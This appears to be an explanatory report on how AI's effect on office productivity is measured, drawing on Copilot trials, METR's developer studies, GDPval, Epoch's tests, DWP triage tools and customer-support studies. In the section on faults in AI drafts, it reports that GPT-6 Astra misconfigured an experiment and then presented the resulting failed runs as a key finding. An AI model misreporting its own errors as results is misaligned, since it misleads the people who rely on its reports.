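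Users' own estimates were different again. When DWP asked them, 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% said between 30 and 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Averaging those answers by the cross-government method gives about 37 minutes. Results for single tasks also differ. For scheduling, the cross-government survey found a saving of 9 minutes and DWP found 19, while the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade showed a loss of about 36 minutes per task. Some of the difference comes from the units, and the last figure is based on 14 cases. But all three evaluations tested the same product at about the same time.

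### Reading the software's logs

Office software records what people do in it, so its logs don't depend on users remembering their activity or being willing to report it. The Department for Business and Trade took its Copilot usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard. About 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week, and about 30% on a given working day. Licence holders averaged 72 actions over 63 working days, or a little over one a day.

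Simple counts like these can help check a survey's results. If people save 26 minutes a day and use Copilot about once a day, each use saves more than 20 minutes, which is plausible for writing up a long meeting but not for an email. The people who answered the cross-government survey probably used Copilot more than the average licence holder at the Department for Business and Trade, so both figures could be right, but 26 minutes is probably too high an average for everyone with a licence.

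Logs can also record how long people spend in email, documents and meetings. A Microsoft trial in 66 firms used such records and allocated licences at random. Logs can mismeasure work, though, because a document left open during a phone call looks like writing, and a person who moves her drafting from Word to a chat window appears to write less.

### Random allocation

In a randomised trial, staff are assigned the tool at random. The groups with and without it then have roughly the same mix of keen and reluctant, quick and slow staff, and are also similar in ways that nobody measured. If the groups are large, any later difference between them very likely comes from the tool.

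A trial can produce two different results because not everyone who gets a licence uses it. Suppose 200 administrators each spend 10 hours a week drafting, and 100 of them, chosen at random, get Copilot licences. Sixty of the 100 use Copilot and save 2 hours a week each, while the other 40 ignore it. The licensed group now averages 8.8 hours of drafting and the unlicensed group still averages 10. The difference of 1.2 hours is the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not people use it, which researchers call the "intent-to-treat" effect.

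The effect on users is the estimated effect on people who use the tool because they were given it:

Effect on users = effect of being offered the tool ÷ (share using it in the offered group − share using it in the other group)

Here the effect on users is 1.2 ÷ 0.6, or 2 hours. If 10 people in the unlicensed group also used their own chatbots and saved 2 hours each, that group would average 9.8 hours. The effect of being offered the tool would fall to 1 hour, and the effect on users would be 1 ÷ 0.5, still 2 hours. The formula assumes that a licence changes nothing for people who don't use it, which can be false if, for example, unlicensed staff have to read longer emails from licensed staff.

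Comparing the 60 users with the 40 people who ignored their licences would bring back the problem that random allocation solved, because people chose whether to use the tool. An administrator deciding whether to learn Copilot needs the effect on users, but a finance director needs the effect of being offered the tool, since she pays for all 100 licences, used or not.

Giving out licences at random does not make the measured gain reliable if participants estimate their own savings. HMRC, the UK tax authority, gave out 3,000 Copilot licences at random across its roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. HMRC adjusted participants' self-reported savings for uneven use and for who answered the survey, and arrived at about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day. This is less than half the cross-government figure, probably in part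 because the trial included staff who had not volunteered.

### Perceived and measured speed

The time people say AI saves them often differs from what researchers measure. In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced software developers use AI on a random selection of their own tasks. The developers expected to finish sooner with it but took about 20% longer, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*.

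*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as arithmetic, simple questions and short pieces of writing. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Other people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds a task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

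People predicted well how long they would need on their own (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but with AI they predicted 43 seconds and took 86. Writing the prompt took 49 of those seconds and reading the answer took 38, so the delay came mostly from the user's side.

Using AI did not correct people's mistaken belief that it was faster. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two without. Those who had used AI were then more convinced that it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group. AI reduced the mental effort people reported by 0.62 points on a 7-point scale, which may be why it seemed faster.

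The time spent prompting an AI matters more for a sum than for a committee paper, where a minute of prompting is small next to three hours of writing. It matters most for the small jobs that fill an administrator's day, such as writing one-line replies and moving a meeting. It is also relevant to the 13 seconds that Copilot users saved on an email in the observed sessions.

Longer work also has hidden time. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), an interview study of system administrators, describes a good deal of uncounted effort spent making AI output usable. The administrators had also begun to judge their manual work by the speed of AI. This is a problem for any survey that asks how long a task would have taken without AI, because people who have not done it by hand for a year have little recent experience to base an answer on.

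Timed trials avoid these errors, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) started a second trial with 57 developers in August 2025. Developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, and their range also included a slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One participant did none of the tasks assigned without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off.

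In a trial, office staff who have had Copilot for two years could also hold back the tasks that suit AI best. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials that randomly assign AI use by person instead of by task, and fixed tasks that everyone does with or without AI. Fixed tasks stop people from choosing which tasks to hold back, but someone has to invent them, and invented tasks lack the complications of real work, such as late emails and contractors who don't answer the phone.

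## How much does AI help with drafting reports?

In the UK diaries, AI saved about 1.3 hours per document on report drafting, even after the Department for Business and Trade's corrections, a better result than for most tasks. But "drafting" in a diary can cover several activities, and AI shortens some of them and lengthens others.

To produce her paper on late repairs, the housing officer has to find her material and decide what the paper will argue and in what order. Then she writes it, checks it against the sources, and revises it after her manager has read it. In invented minutes, her afternoon might look like this:

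| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding material | 45 | 35 |
| Structuring | 25 | 20 |
| Drafting | 70 | 10 |
| Checking | 20 | 40 |
| Revising | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 180 | 120 |

Writing the text takes an hour less, but checking takes 20 minutes more because she did not write the sentences and has to work out where each figure came from. A faster chatbot could save her at most another 10 minutes. Any larger gain has to come from the other steps, the longest of which is now checking.

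### The early experiments

The first well-known trial ran in early 2023, using the version of ChatGPT that was then free. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, reports and delicate emails. Everyone did the first task unaided, and a random half could use ChatGPT on the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised grades by 18%.

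With a 40% cut in time, a writer could finish about 1.7 such tasks in the time one used to take. But each task lasted only 20 to 30 minutes and required no internal information from the writer's employer, so the trial mostly measured drafting.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested GPT-4's effect on longer and harder work by 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One set of 18 tasks involved inventing and marketing a new product. Consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher.

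The researchers chose another task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it. The consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed what the numbers meant. Those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. In the housing officer's case, the spreadsheet might show that one contractor is the slowest, while an email explains that this contractor gets all the jobs involving asbestos. A paper written from the spreadsheet alone would read well but wrongly blame that contractor for being slow.

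Today's models would probably catch many of the clues that GPT-4 missed, so the 19-point figure is out of date. But the consultants couldn't tell beforehand whether a task was within the model's ability, and that difficulty is still relevant.

Marsal and Perkowski (2025) found that staff at Slovakia's central bank produced better work in less time when they used AI. However, gains tend to be smaller in workplaces than in controlled trials. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put them at 15–30% in field experiments and 20–60% in controlled ones. They also found that more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Inexperienced workers' large gains on such tasks may come partly from "passive pasting", the review's term for handing in the AI's text unchanged. Gains from this kind of automation are little evidence of how well people write with AI's help.

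### Planning before drafting

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of writing with AI. In the experiment, 297 American workers each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one for a city deciding whether to give its employees a four-day week and one for a firm moving to hybrid work. For the first brief, about half the workers had to plan before they got a draft. They used on-screen panels to enter the message, the reader and the result they wanted, and then the structure and the main considerations.

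People who planned their first brief took 27.8 minutes, against 16.4 for the rest, and their briefs scored 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, a small gain for 11 more minutes of work. For the second brief nobody had the panels and both groups took just under 11 minutes, but the people who had planned the first time still scored 0.07 points higher. They had started giving the AI clearer goals and breaking the work into parts. Both briefs were written in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether the habit lasts.

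The workers who planned wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful. In a survey of how useful the tool was, the method that produced worse briefs would have scored higher.

### GDPval: AI against professionals

In September 2025 OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on whole pieces of work. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience from 44 occupations, including administrative services managers, medical secretaries, compliance officers and editors. Each wrote assignments based on real work and produced the finished document, spreadsheet or slides. An assignment consists of a request, often with reference files, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 assignments, and the published results come from 220 of them.

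AI models then did the same assignments. Other professionals from the same occupation acted as graders. They looked at the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled results. A model "wins" if the grader prefers its work to the professional's and "ties" if the grader finds the two equally good. Comparing one set of results took more than an hour on average.

The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Seven months later the figure was far higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives these shares of wins or ties:

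| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These are OpenAI's figures for its own products and its rivals'. The gap between the top two models is too small to mean much, since in the original test two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The grading was also not fully blind, because graders could sometimes have guessed the model from the writing. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes mentioned its own name.

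It is harder to tell how newer models compare with professionals. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, in which an AI judge compares two models' answers to the same request (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*). It uses the results to rate models, much as chess players are rated. Claude Opus 5.5 led its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points. The rating helps an office choose between models, but it does not compare them with professionals.

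Appearance affected the first results too. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* puts Claude's win rate at 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5's was 22%. The plain-text assignments came from different occupations than the others, so layout may not explain the whole gap. Headings and other layout also affected the scores given by the AI judge that Kewenig and colleagues used to mark their briefs, so they removed the formatting before marking. Layout could easily sway a person comparing two reports as well.

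### From a winning draft to a time saving

A model finishes a GDPval assignment very quickly. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professionals, but somebody still has to read what it produced and deal with the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues work out the time for a person who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result is not good enough:

Time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H

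Doing a job by hand took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and 39% of its results were good enough. If a person redoes the other 61% by hand, the average time with AI is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves 44 minutes per job, so the work goes 1.12 times as fast.

By the same formula, trying the AI takes less time overall only if the time spent on the model and the review, about 113 minutes, is less than the average time saved, w × 404 minutes. The model therefore has to succeed at least 28% of the time. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so a professional who used it this way would have needed about an hour longer than one who worked without it.

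A person could also keep asking until a result is good enough. With GPT-5, this takes about 113 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand. The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to fail and takes equally long to review. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that these assumptions are too harsh, since people improve their instructions and get quicker at reviewing.

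If a model succeeded 84.9% of the time, counting ties as successes, and nothing else changed, one attempt would take 4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404, or about 175 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast as working by hand. Review takes up 109 of those minutes, so even a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, unless people reviewed less of what it wrote.

The 109 minutes are a rough estimate. They come from graders who compared at least two pieces of work on a job they had not been doing themselves, so a housing officer who knows her own spreadsheet would probably be quicker. But the graders did not have to correct the work or answer a committee's questions about it afterwards. The formula also leaves out the time a manager spends reviewing work done by hand, which makes AI look worse.

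The 44-minute estimate was also calculated as if every losing draft were useless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at GPT-5's losing drafts. The experts preferred 23% of them to the professional's version and rated nearly half acceptable but weaker. An office would repair many of these drafts instead of starting again, so the real saving was probably larger.

The experts rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as "catastrophic", such as an insult to a customer or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, about one in 55 assignments had a catastrophic result. Saving 44 minutes on each of 55 assignments adds up to about 40 hours. If one catastrophic result got past the reviewer and took a 40-hour week to fix, it would cancel that saving.

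AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that in an MIT study the share of AI outputs that needed no edits rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% a year later. Somebody still had to read every output to find the roughly 35% that needed edits, because the overall rate does not show which ones they are.

### When the brief is unclear

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes GDPval's tasks as "well-specified". The writer gets a request for a specific product and files containing everything needed to produce it. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, on an organisation's own software, or on talking to other people.

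In practice, the housing officer's manager might give her a one-line brief: "Can you do something on repairs for the committee?" She knows that last spring the chair promised faster repairs, one contract is up for renewal in June, and the committee doesn't read past page two. A chatbot can use these facts only if she types them in or a connected tool finds them in her files, and some may not be written down anywhere.

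Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the test is also limited because it is "one-shot" and leaves out the revisions that follow a client's comments.

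Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find context and use tools themselves, and Epoch marked their work against the checklist it would use for an employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

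The result changed little with the next models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for employees. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes its models' professional outputs as matching industry standards.

The tests use different standards. A model ties on GDPval if it does as well on an assignment as one professional, whose work may have had faults, but it passes Epoch's test only if it meets the whole checklist. Epoch is a single research organisation that used a small set of tasks, so its results may not apply to a council office. They do suggest that nearly every report could still need revision even if a model scores 85% on GDPval.

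AI appears to help more with tasks that recur in the same form. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. OpenAI says that one of its employees automated a weekly business report and saves 5 to 10 hours a week. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the saving is plausible. If a housing officer writes the same committee paper every quarter, she has to explain the audience, sources and format to the AI only once. For a one-off paper, she might spend as long explaining it as she would have spent writing it.

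### Faults in AI drafts

An AI draft can cite a source that does not exist. A language model produces text that fits the patterns it has learned, and references follow a very regular pattern of surname, year and plausible title. Checking that a source exists takes a minute or two, but checking that it supports the sentence takes longer because somebody has to read it.

Wrong figures are harder to spot. All the models in the first GDPval results sometimes invented data or miscalculated. If the draft says that repairs took 23 days on average and the true figure is 32, the sentence still looks normal. The housing officer would have to check every number against the spreadsheet, which is what much of her extra 20 minutes is for.

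In other cases the numbers are right but the explanation is wrong. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Hong and colleagues write that it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Similarly, a draft could report a sharp rise in unfinished repairs when the new entries are jobs that tenants had cancelled. To catch this kind of error, the checker has to know how the data were produced, and someone who has read only the draft may not.

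Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that AI tends to improve each person's creative work while making a group's work less varied. Readers can notice this sameness only by comparing reports. A committee that receives papers from eight departments, all with the same headings and the same cautious recommendations, may struggle to tell which one describes a serious problem.

Software can take over some of the checking. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long instruction to turn its files into images, look at them and fix any problems before handing them in. GPT-5 then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Serious formatting errors in slides fell only from 86% to 64%. Graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often than before. These checks mostly covered presentation, so they would not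 correct a figure that GPT-5 had copied from the wrong column.

People don't always check carefully either. Kewenig and colleagues cite several studies in which people accepted AI output with little scrutiny and became more confident in themselves. Checking is also the easiest step to cut when time is short. If the housing officer skims the draft for 5 minutes instead of checking it for 40, her time saving rises from 60 minutes to 95, and both a survey and a diary would record the larger saving. Her manager or the committee then has to find the errors she missed, or ends up acting on them.

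## Can AI sort and route incoming work?

Sorting errors are harder to notice than weak writing in a committee paper, which a manager can still find. If software files a message about a smell of gas with the parking permits, the message may go unread for days.

### What software does and what people keep

When a tenant sends a handwritten letter, somebody has to read it, work out what it is about, judge how soon it needs an answer, send it to the right team and draft a reply. If the team can't settle the matter, somebody has to pass it to a manager.

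Organisations commonly automate reading and classifying incoming work. DWP, which runs the UK's benefits system, describes in *CMG Return Letters processing* a tool that extracts addresses and reference numbers from undelivered child maintenance letters. Classification often determines routing, because everything labelled "change of address" can go to the same place.

When software helps judge urgency, it usually flags an item and a person decides what to do about it. When it helps with drafting, it often suggests a reply for a person to send. Some public bodies let software answer general questions on its own. The Government of Canada (2025) tested a tool that received 2,866 questions on subjects such as visas, tax and pensions in 16.5 days. Experts checked 994 of the answers and put accuracy at 95%.

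### One thousand messages

Suppose the council's inbox receives 1,000 messages a week, of which 50 are urgent. A sorting system flags 140 messages as urgent. It catches 45 of the 50 urgent messages, misses 5, and wrongly flags 95 others.

The system's recall, the share of urgent messages it flagged, was 90% (45 of 50). Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were urgent, was 32% (45 of 140). About two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, so a manager who hears that the system is "90% accurate" may wrongly expect nine in ten flags to be right.

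If a message takes a minute to read, the false alarms take up only 95 minutes a week. Staff who read only the flagged messages save 860 minutes but miss 5 urgent messages, so the system is worth using only if each miss does less harm, on average, than losing 172 minutes of work (860 ÷ 5). A late reply about a room booking probably does less harm than that, but a missed report of a gas leak could do far more.

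Sorting systems usually give each message a score and flag those above a threshold, which the organisation can move. These are invented figures for the same 1,000 messages:

| Threshold | Flagged | Urgent caught | Urgent missed | Left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 35 | 15 | 940 |
| Middle | 140 | 45 | 5 | 860 |
| Low | 300 | 49 | 1 | 700 |

If staff lose less than 8 minutes to each miss, the high threshold takes the least total time. The middle threshold is best from 8 to 40 minutes and the low threshold from 40 to 700. Above 700 minutes, staff should read everything. The low threshold becomes better than the middle one at 40 minutes because it takes 160 more minutes of reading and avoids four misses. Above that point the middle threshold is no longer the best choice, although it still takes less time than reading everything until a miss loses staff 172 minutes.

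Staff can also read everything but start with the flagged messages. This saves no reading time, but urgent messages get read sooner. If one person reads 1,000 messages in random order, an urgent message waits about 500 minutes on average. Reading the 140 flagged messages first cuts that average to about 120 minutes, although the 5 urgent messages that weren't flagged wait slightly longer than before, about 570 minutes.

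An office that reads only the flagged messages can measure the system's precision but not its recall, because the urgent messages the system missed are in the pile nobody reads. To estimate recall, staff have to read a random sample of the unflagged messages. If they read 86 a week, a tenth of the pile, they would find no urgent message in about six weeks out of ten, which could look like proof that the system misses nothing. Over ten weeks they would find about five, which implies about 50 misses in total against 450 catches, or 90% recall. That estimate is still rough, since finding two would have implied 96% and finding eight 85%.

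### Urgent messages and letters at DWP

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses flags to prioritise messages from people who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes or out of work. Claimants write to their case managers in an online journal, and a tool described in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (October 2025) screens about 2 million of these messages a month for signs that someone may come to harm. The tool, which is not a language model, searches for particular words and phrases, gives each one a weight, and flags the message if the resulting probability passes a threshold. Staff used to add the flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

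In 2024 the tool's precision was 15.3% and its recall 79.7%, so about 85 in 100 flags were false alarms and about one in five urgent messages got no flag. Low precision is normal when the target is rare. About 1% of the messages in the data DWP used to build the tool were urgent, so flags placed at random would have been right about 1% of the time. If the same share of live messages were urgent, the tool would catch about 16,000 urgent messages a month, miss 4,000 and raise 88,000 false alarms. Case managers still read and answer unflagged messages, so the urgent ones among them get a slower reply.

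The tool's true recall may be lower than 79.7%. DWP acknowledges that the specialists whose flags trained the tool looked only at messages containing certain key words. Urgent messages without those words therefore entered the data as non-urgent. If DWP measured recall against the same flags, it did not count a miss when the tool failed to flag one of these messages.

A newer DWP system sorts about 25,000 letters and documents a day that do not arrive on a standard form. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (November 2025), the system turns each scanned page, including handwriting, into text and removes personal data. A language model then looks for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as a risk of suicide or domestic abuse. Letters without such signs get one of nine labels, such as a change of address. Trained staff review the daily list of possibly vulnerable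 people before passing it on, and the older casework process continues alongside the new system.

There is little evidence on the model's accuracy. Before launch, DWP tested the model, which Facebook released in 2019, on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. It passed every test, but a system that misses 18% of letters would still get 15 out of 15 right about one time in twenty. Invented letters are also likely to be clearer than real ones. After launch, staff reviewed the output daily and adjusted the thresholds. DWP says precision improved, but its public record gives no figures for precision or recall.

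DWP lists privacy and equality assessments, a review by the government's internal auditors and an external assessment, and says no key risk emerged. The magazine Big Issue reported that Mel Stride, then the minister in charge, said the technology "massively outperforms human beings", but the published tests don't support so strong a claim. In the same article, the anti-poverty charity Turn2us objected that many people already distrust how DWP uses such technology.

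Ranking messages also means deciding whose need comes first, and models differ on this. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five language models played a professor whom researchers emailed to ask for an article, a dataset or a CV. Every model approved every request that arrived alone. When a model could approve only one of two, the three large models tended to favour the person from a poorer country, while the two small ones favoured the person from the Global North. A professor's inbox is very different from a benefits office's, and an organisation can tell a model its priorities. But an office that replaces one model with another could change who waits longest, and testing messages one at a time would not reveal the change.

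### Consultation responses

Governments consult the public before changing a rule, and officials then have to work out what thousands of people said. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Misfiling one response matters much less than misfiling one email, because officials mainly want to know which arguments came up most often.

The UK government's AI team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to sort consultation responses. Consult reads all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit the list, and then a language model assigns each response to one or more themes. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked every assignment and corrected those they disagreed with.

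The officials changed nothing in 60% of responses. Makinson and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult gives a response theme A and the official gives it A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult's average F1 was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, two people who sorted the same responses scored 0.81 against each other. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which suits consultations but not urgent messages. The council's inbox system catches 90% of urgent messages at the middle threshold but would score only 0.47.

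The Scottish officials saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which probably made them agree with it more often. The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and tested it blind against responses that people had already sorted. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (December 2025) reports that the tool was accurate. *DfT aims to save up to 70% by using AI* (Huseyin, 2026) reports that the department estimates the tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. These savings could reach £4 million a year, but Highways Magazine notes that this is the value of staff time freed for other work, not a cut in spending.

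Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more to policy than the exact counts, and that the officials' corrections hardly changed the order. Themes moved by about one place on average, but even that can matter at the top of the list. On one question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A second with 250. The evaluation describes the top three as unchanged because it contained the same three themes, but a minister who asked for the most common concern would have received a different answer.

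Consult was also poor at identifying responses that fitted none of its themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Part of the gap arose because the officials had edited the themes before the sorting began. When they looked again, they found that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of these responses.

Checking a response took a median of 23 seconds, and officials said they would rather not check them all. On its next big job, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* (October 2025). Checking every response at 23 seconds each would have taken about 320 hours, so the experts evidently did not check them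 all.

Consult agreed with each of two groups of experts more closely than the groups agreed with each other, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against them, compared with 0.74 between the groups. The government also says that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This second comparison overstates Consult's advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one.

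Checking a sample makes more sense for consultations than for urgent messages. A random sample of 1,000 responses out of 50,000 would show how common a theme is to within about three percentage points, but it could easily miss the one response in which a water engineer explains why a proposal won't work. The water review's staff dealt with this by personally reading the responses from organisations with a stake in the industry.

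Accurate sorting does not help if the responses are fake. Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, reports that the UK health department classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping as the work of bots, and left them out of its analysis. Almost all of the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes. A tool that sorted every response perfectly would have reported opposition as the main view, so someone has to check who wrote the responses before anyone counts the themes. Genuine messages are increasing too, because AI makes it easy to write a complaint, and TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that UK public bodies are struggling with the volume.

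### Customer support

Support agents do all of triage in one conversation. They identify the customer's problem, reply, and pass on what they can't solve. The best-known study of AI in this job, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 agents who worked mostly from the Philippines, answering technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The chats averaged about 40 minutes.

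The company introduced an AI assistant, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It used an early GPT model trained further on the company's past chats, with the best agents' conversations marked as examples. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

Agents got the assistant at different times because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget limited the number of licences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered start to compare each agent's change in output with the change among agents who did not yet have the assistant. For example, if one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 solved problems an hour after getting the assistant, while a colleague still waiting for it goes from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 problems an hour.

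The actual estimate was also 0.3 more problems solved an hour, a 15% rise from about 2. Chats became about 9% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Quality held steady on average. The share of chats that solved the problem rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction did not change. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager, so fewer chats needed escalating.

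The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Agents who had the assistant from their first day were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took agents without it eight to ten months to reach. Among the best agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The assistant had learned from people like them, so its suggestions taught them little and may have led them to send a quick answer instead of writing a better one themselves.

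Managers chose who got the tool and when, and they may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. Agents who eventually got it were already solving more problems than those who never did. The estimated gain was 15% after adjusting for differences between individual agents, and 24% without that adjustment. In a small pilot that assigned the tool at random, the gains were of a similar size, but only 22 agents had the tool. The 15% also comes from one company using a 2020 model, and it is at the bottom of the range that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give for field experiments.

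In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a later, fully randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. It covered 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience and ran for four weeks in early 2024. Customers started with a chatbot, and those it couldn't help went on to a human agent. About half the agents, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

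Agents used the tool's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Access to the tool cut the time taken to identify the problem by 7.9%, and using it cut that time by 27.6%. But identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat, so even the larger cut saves only about 10 seconds. Whole chats were 1.1% shorter with access to the tool and 4.1% shorter with use.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. A firm that looked only at speed and ratings would have missed this. Ni and colleagues point out that the company had not changed its rules on what agents could offer. An agent who recognised a refund problem sooner had no more power to grant the refund.

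Access to the tool raised ratings most for the agents who had the lowest ratings before the trial, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell by 0.3 points and slightly more customers came back. The tool had not given these agents worse suggestions, and they used it less than anyone else. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted the way they worked. Agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents who used the tool took longer to reply to a customer because they spent more time in other chats. Half of that time went to starting work on another customer's problem.

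## Can AI do an executive assistant's work?

An executive assistant has more freedom to act than a customer service agent, because the executive she works for delegates some authority to her. She can send emails in the executive's name, move meetings and pay for travel. A tool that took over her work would need the same access and the judgement to use it well.

The work falls into six parts. Each has steps that need only text and steps that need something more, as in these examples from the council director's office:

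| Part of the job | Text only | Permission to act | The director's preferences | Other people's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Summarising a thread | Sending a reply | Whom to answer first | Getting an answer back |
| Calendar | Listing clashes | Moving an appointment | Which hour she keeps free | Settling on a new time |
| Meetings | Writing up a transcript | Sending out the minutes | Which remarks to leave out | Ending half an hour early |
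| Travel | Comparing trains | Paying for the hotel | Whether she will take the last train | Getting a night refunded |
| Preparation | Summarising the papers | Opening confidential files | What she has already read | Getting a late paper from its author |
| Follow-up | Listing who promised what | Sending reminders | Whom not to chase | Getting them to do it |

A chat assistant can do the text-based steps if someone pastes in the material. Giving an agent permission to act is mostly a matter of settings, since an IT department can connect it to the director's accounts. Her preferences are harder to supply, because some are in old emails and others are known only to her executive assistant.

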